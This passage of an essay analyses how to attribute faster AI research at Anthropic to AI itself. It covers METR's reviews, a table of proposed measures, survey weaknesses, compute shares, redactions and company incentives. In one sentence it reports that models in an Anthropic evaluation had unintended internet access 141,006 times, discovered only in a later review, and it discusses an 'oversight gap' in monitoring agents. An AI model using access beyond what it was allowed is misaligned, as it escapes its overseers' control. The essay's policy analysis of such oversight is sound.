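METR's finding of no obvious bottleneck over the next year counts against that last argument, though Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the finding. On the looser reading, Cotra's conclusion is reasonable for October, and for July the evidence supports little more than METR's "plausible". On the stricter reading, Anthropic probably hasn't crossed the threshold. The company could defend either reading, but its public statements don't commit it to one, so it is difficult to hold the company to the policy.

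### What companies should record

Measurements made for this purpose would leave less room for argument. In March 2026, Chan and colleagues proposed more than a dozen that companies, governments and outside groups could track. Anthropic followed with three of its own, reported on 17 September in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026). These cover how much AI research AI performs, how well the company oversees its agents' actions, and how it allocates compute. The table shows what the most relevant measures could contribute to attribution.

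| Measure | Proposed by | What it helps to test | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of researchers | Chan and colleagues | Whether unusually fast hiring explains the speed-up | Moving staff from products to research changes the total for research without any hiring |
| Division of compute between uses | Both | Whether researchers had more chips for experiments, or the company took chips from safety work | Shares hide growth in the total |
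| Capital share, the part of research spending that doesn't go on people | Chan and colleagues | Whether the company is replacing labour with chips and AI | A rise in chip prices raises the share without adding computing power |
| Researchers' use of time | Chan and colleagues | Whether AI freed people from coding | People may spend the freed time on work of little value |
| Staff surveys | Chan and colleagues | Whether AI help grew enough to explain the speed-up | People overestimate their own gains |
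| Trials comparing people and AI | Chan and colleagues | Whether AI can do the work that the company credits to it | Trial tasks may be tidier than real research |
| Share of research led by AI | Anthropic | Whether AI directs research or only assists | It says little about how much faster the research goes |
| Oversight of agents | Both | Whether records can show who made a decision | A complete log is no use if nobody examines it |

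No single row is enough, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge about their own list. If a company's staff report a large uplift while its hiring and experiment compute grow at their usual rates, the company has a good case for crediting AI with the faster progress. If experiment compute also jumped, the same survey result would support crediting AI with a much smaller share of it.

Surveys are the easiest of these measures to collect and probably the easiest to misread. The twelvefold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported, for instance, came from informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji reactions. Brinsa reports that METR treated the result as very loose evidence. A company could ask a random sample of researchers an identically worded question every quarter and collect examples of the work behind each answer. Even if the reported uplift were too high, a sudden change in it would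 be worth investigating.

The first value Anthropic published for AI-led research is 26%, according to *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), a summary on the Korean PyTorch community's forum. It would be easy to confuse this with METR's 80%. The 26% is a share of research activity, and the 80% is a share of an increase in pace. Suppose AI had taken over 26% of researchers' old work and helped with nothing else. They could finish that old work in 74% of the time:

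1 / 0.74 = 1.35

An uplift of 1.35 is far too small to explain a doubling. But AI also speeds up the research that people lead, so the 26% doesn't contradict METR. The 26% is more useful for tracking the shift from AI assisting research to AI directing it. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027. The extrapolation assumes that the remaining work is no harder to hand over than the first quarter of the work was. It is probably harder, because companies usually automate the easiest work first.

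Compute allocation is the most useful of Anthropic's three measures for dividing credit, if the company publishes growth as well as shares. If a company triples its total compute and experiments keep 40% of it, the published share stays the same even though researchers have three times as much compute. An index of experiment compute, set at 100 in October 2025, would show this growth without revealing how many chips the company owns. Tadepalli's dispute with METR depends largely on that series.

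Chan and colleagues define an oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. This measure mainly concerns safety, but records that help people oversee agents can also help an investigator trace who proposed an idea or approved an experiment. However, keeping records doesn't ensure that anyone reviews them. Mowshowitz notes that models in one Anthropic evaluation had unintended internet access 141,006 times, and that the company discovered this only in a later review prompted by events at OpenAI.

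### Secrecy and checking

Brinsa cites a defence of the November redactions by Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its responsible scaling officer. McCandlish accepted that the redactions would make METR's conclusions harder for outsiders to check, but he defended them because the material had commercial value and competitors might use it to speed up. Someone worried about rapid AI progress should take the second reason seriously.

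The risk of helping rivals is a better reason to hide methods than to hide totals. Outsiders could do much of the attribution if Anthropic published growth rates for staff, experiment compute and agent use, along with its own estimates of the acceleration and the chance that it is above 2. Rivals could not learn from these figures how to train a better model, though they might learn where Anthropic was investing.

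Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting for the more sensitive measures, perhaps publishing only totals for the industry. Totals would give companies little protection because there are so few leading developers. If three report, any two can share their figures and subtract them from the total to find the third's. An industry total also can't show whether one company has crossed its own threshold, so somebody outside the company still has to see its figures.

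Outside reviewers can do that, but the terms vary a good deal. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report for their October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither. METR saw far more for its November review and assessment, but Anthropic redacted most of the assessment's key evidence. The public therefore got better-informed conclusions from METR's greater access, but not much more evidence it could check.

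Anthropic now plans to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. These evaluators could provide a second estimate of AI's share of the speedup. Under the company's policy, formal external reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and must assess whether its redactions are reasonable.

Delay is also a problem. METR published its review on 5 November, 16 weeks after the date that the August Risk Report covered. If Anthropic was moving at twice its old pace, it made about 32 weeks of old-pace progress in that time. A review this late can help correct the record, but it comes too late to inform decisions about the models it covers. A short monthly table of growth rates would be more useful for those decisions than a long report twice a year.

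### Reasons to overstate or understate

Companies gain from both kinds of error. A large acceleration attracts investors and researchers, and Chan and Huamani reported that Anthropic's share sale could be the largest ever. A large acceleration also supports Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's call for the industry to slow down. A figure just under 2 lets a company avoid an awkward announcement and the duties that come with the threshold, and it gives rivals less reason to hurry.

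It is therefore more useful to ask what the company wanted from its audience than to distrust all its statements. In a Risk Report, "not yet by a factor of 2" is the convenient answer, so it needs strong support. In a filing for investors, the company may be glad to report faster progress but less glad to admit that it is close to a danger threshold. The private sentence about plausibly exceeding 2 is more credible than either, because Anthropic wrote it for readers who could see the data and it weakened Anthropic's own conclusion.

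The people who judge whether the threshold has been met also have a stake in the answer. Amodei and McCandlish, who give final approval to the Risk Report, helped found the company and presumably own shares in it. This doesn't make them dishonest, and the policy provides some protection. Staff can report breaches anonymously, and at least 200 employees must see the full report, though most of those employees probably own shares too.

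OpenAI has also argued that disclosing risks and safeguards isn't enough, and that the public needs to understand how AI is driving research inside the companies. If several companies published the same measures with the same definitions, each would find it harder to pick whichever figure suited its audience. Companies could still report false figures, but outsiders could check reported hiring against job records, and reported compute against what is publicly known about data centres.
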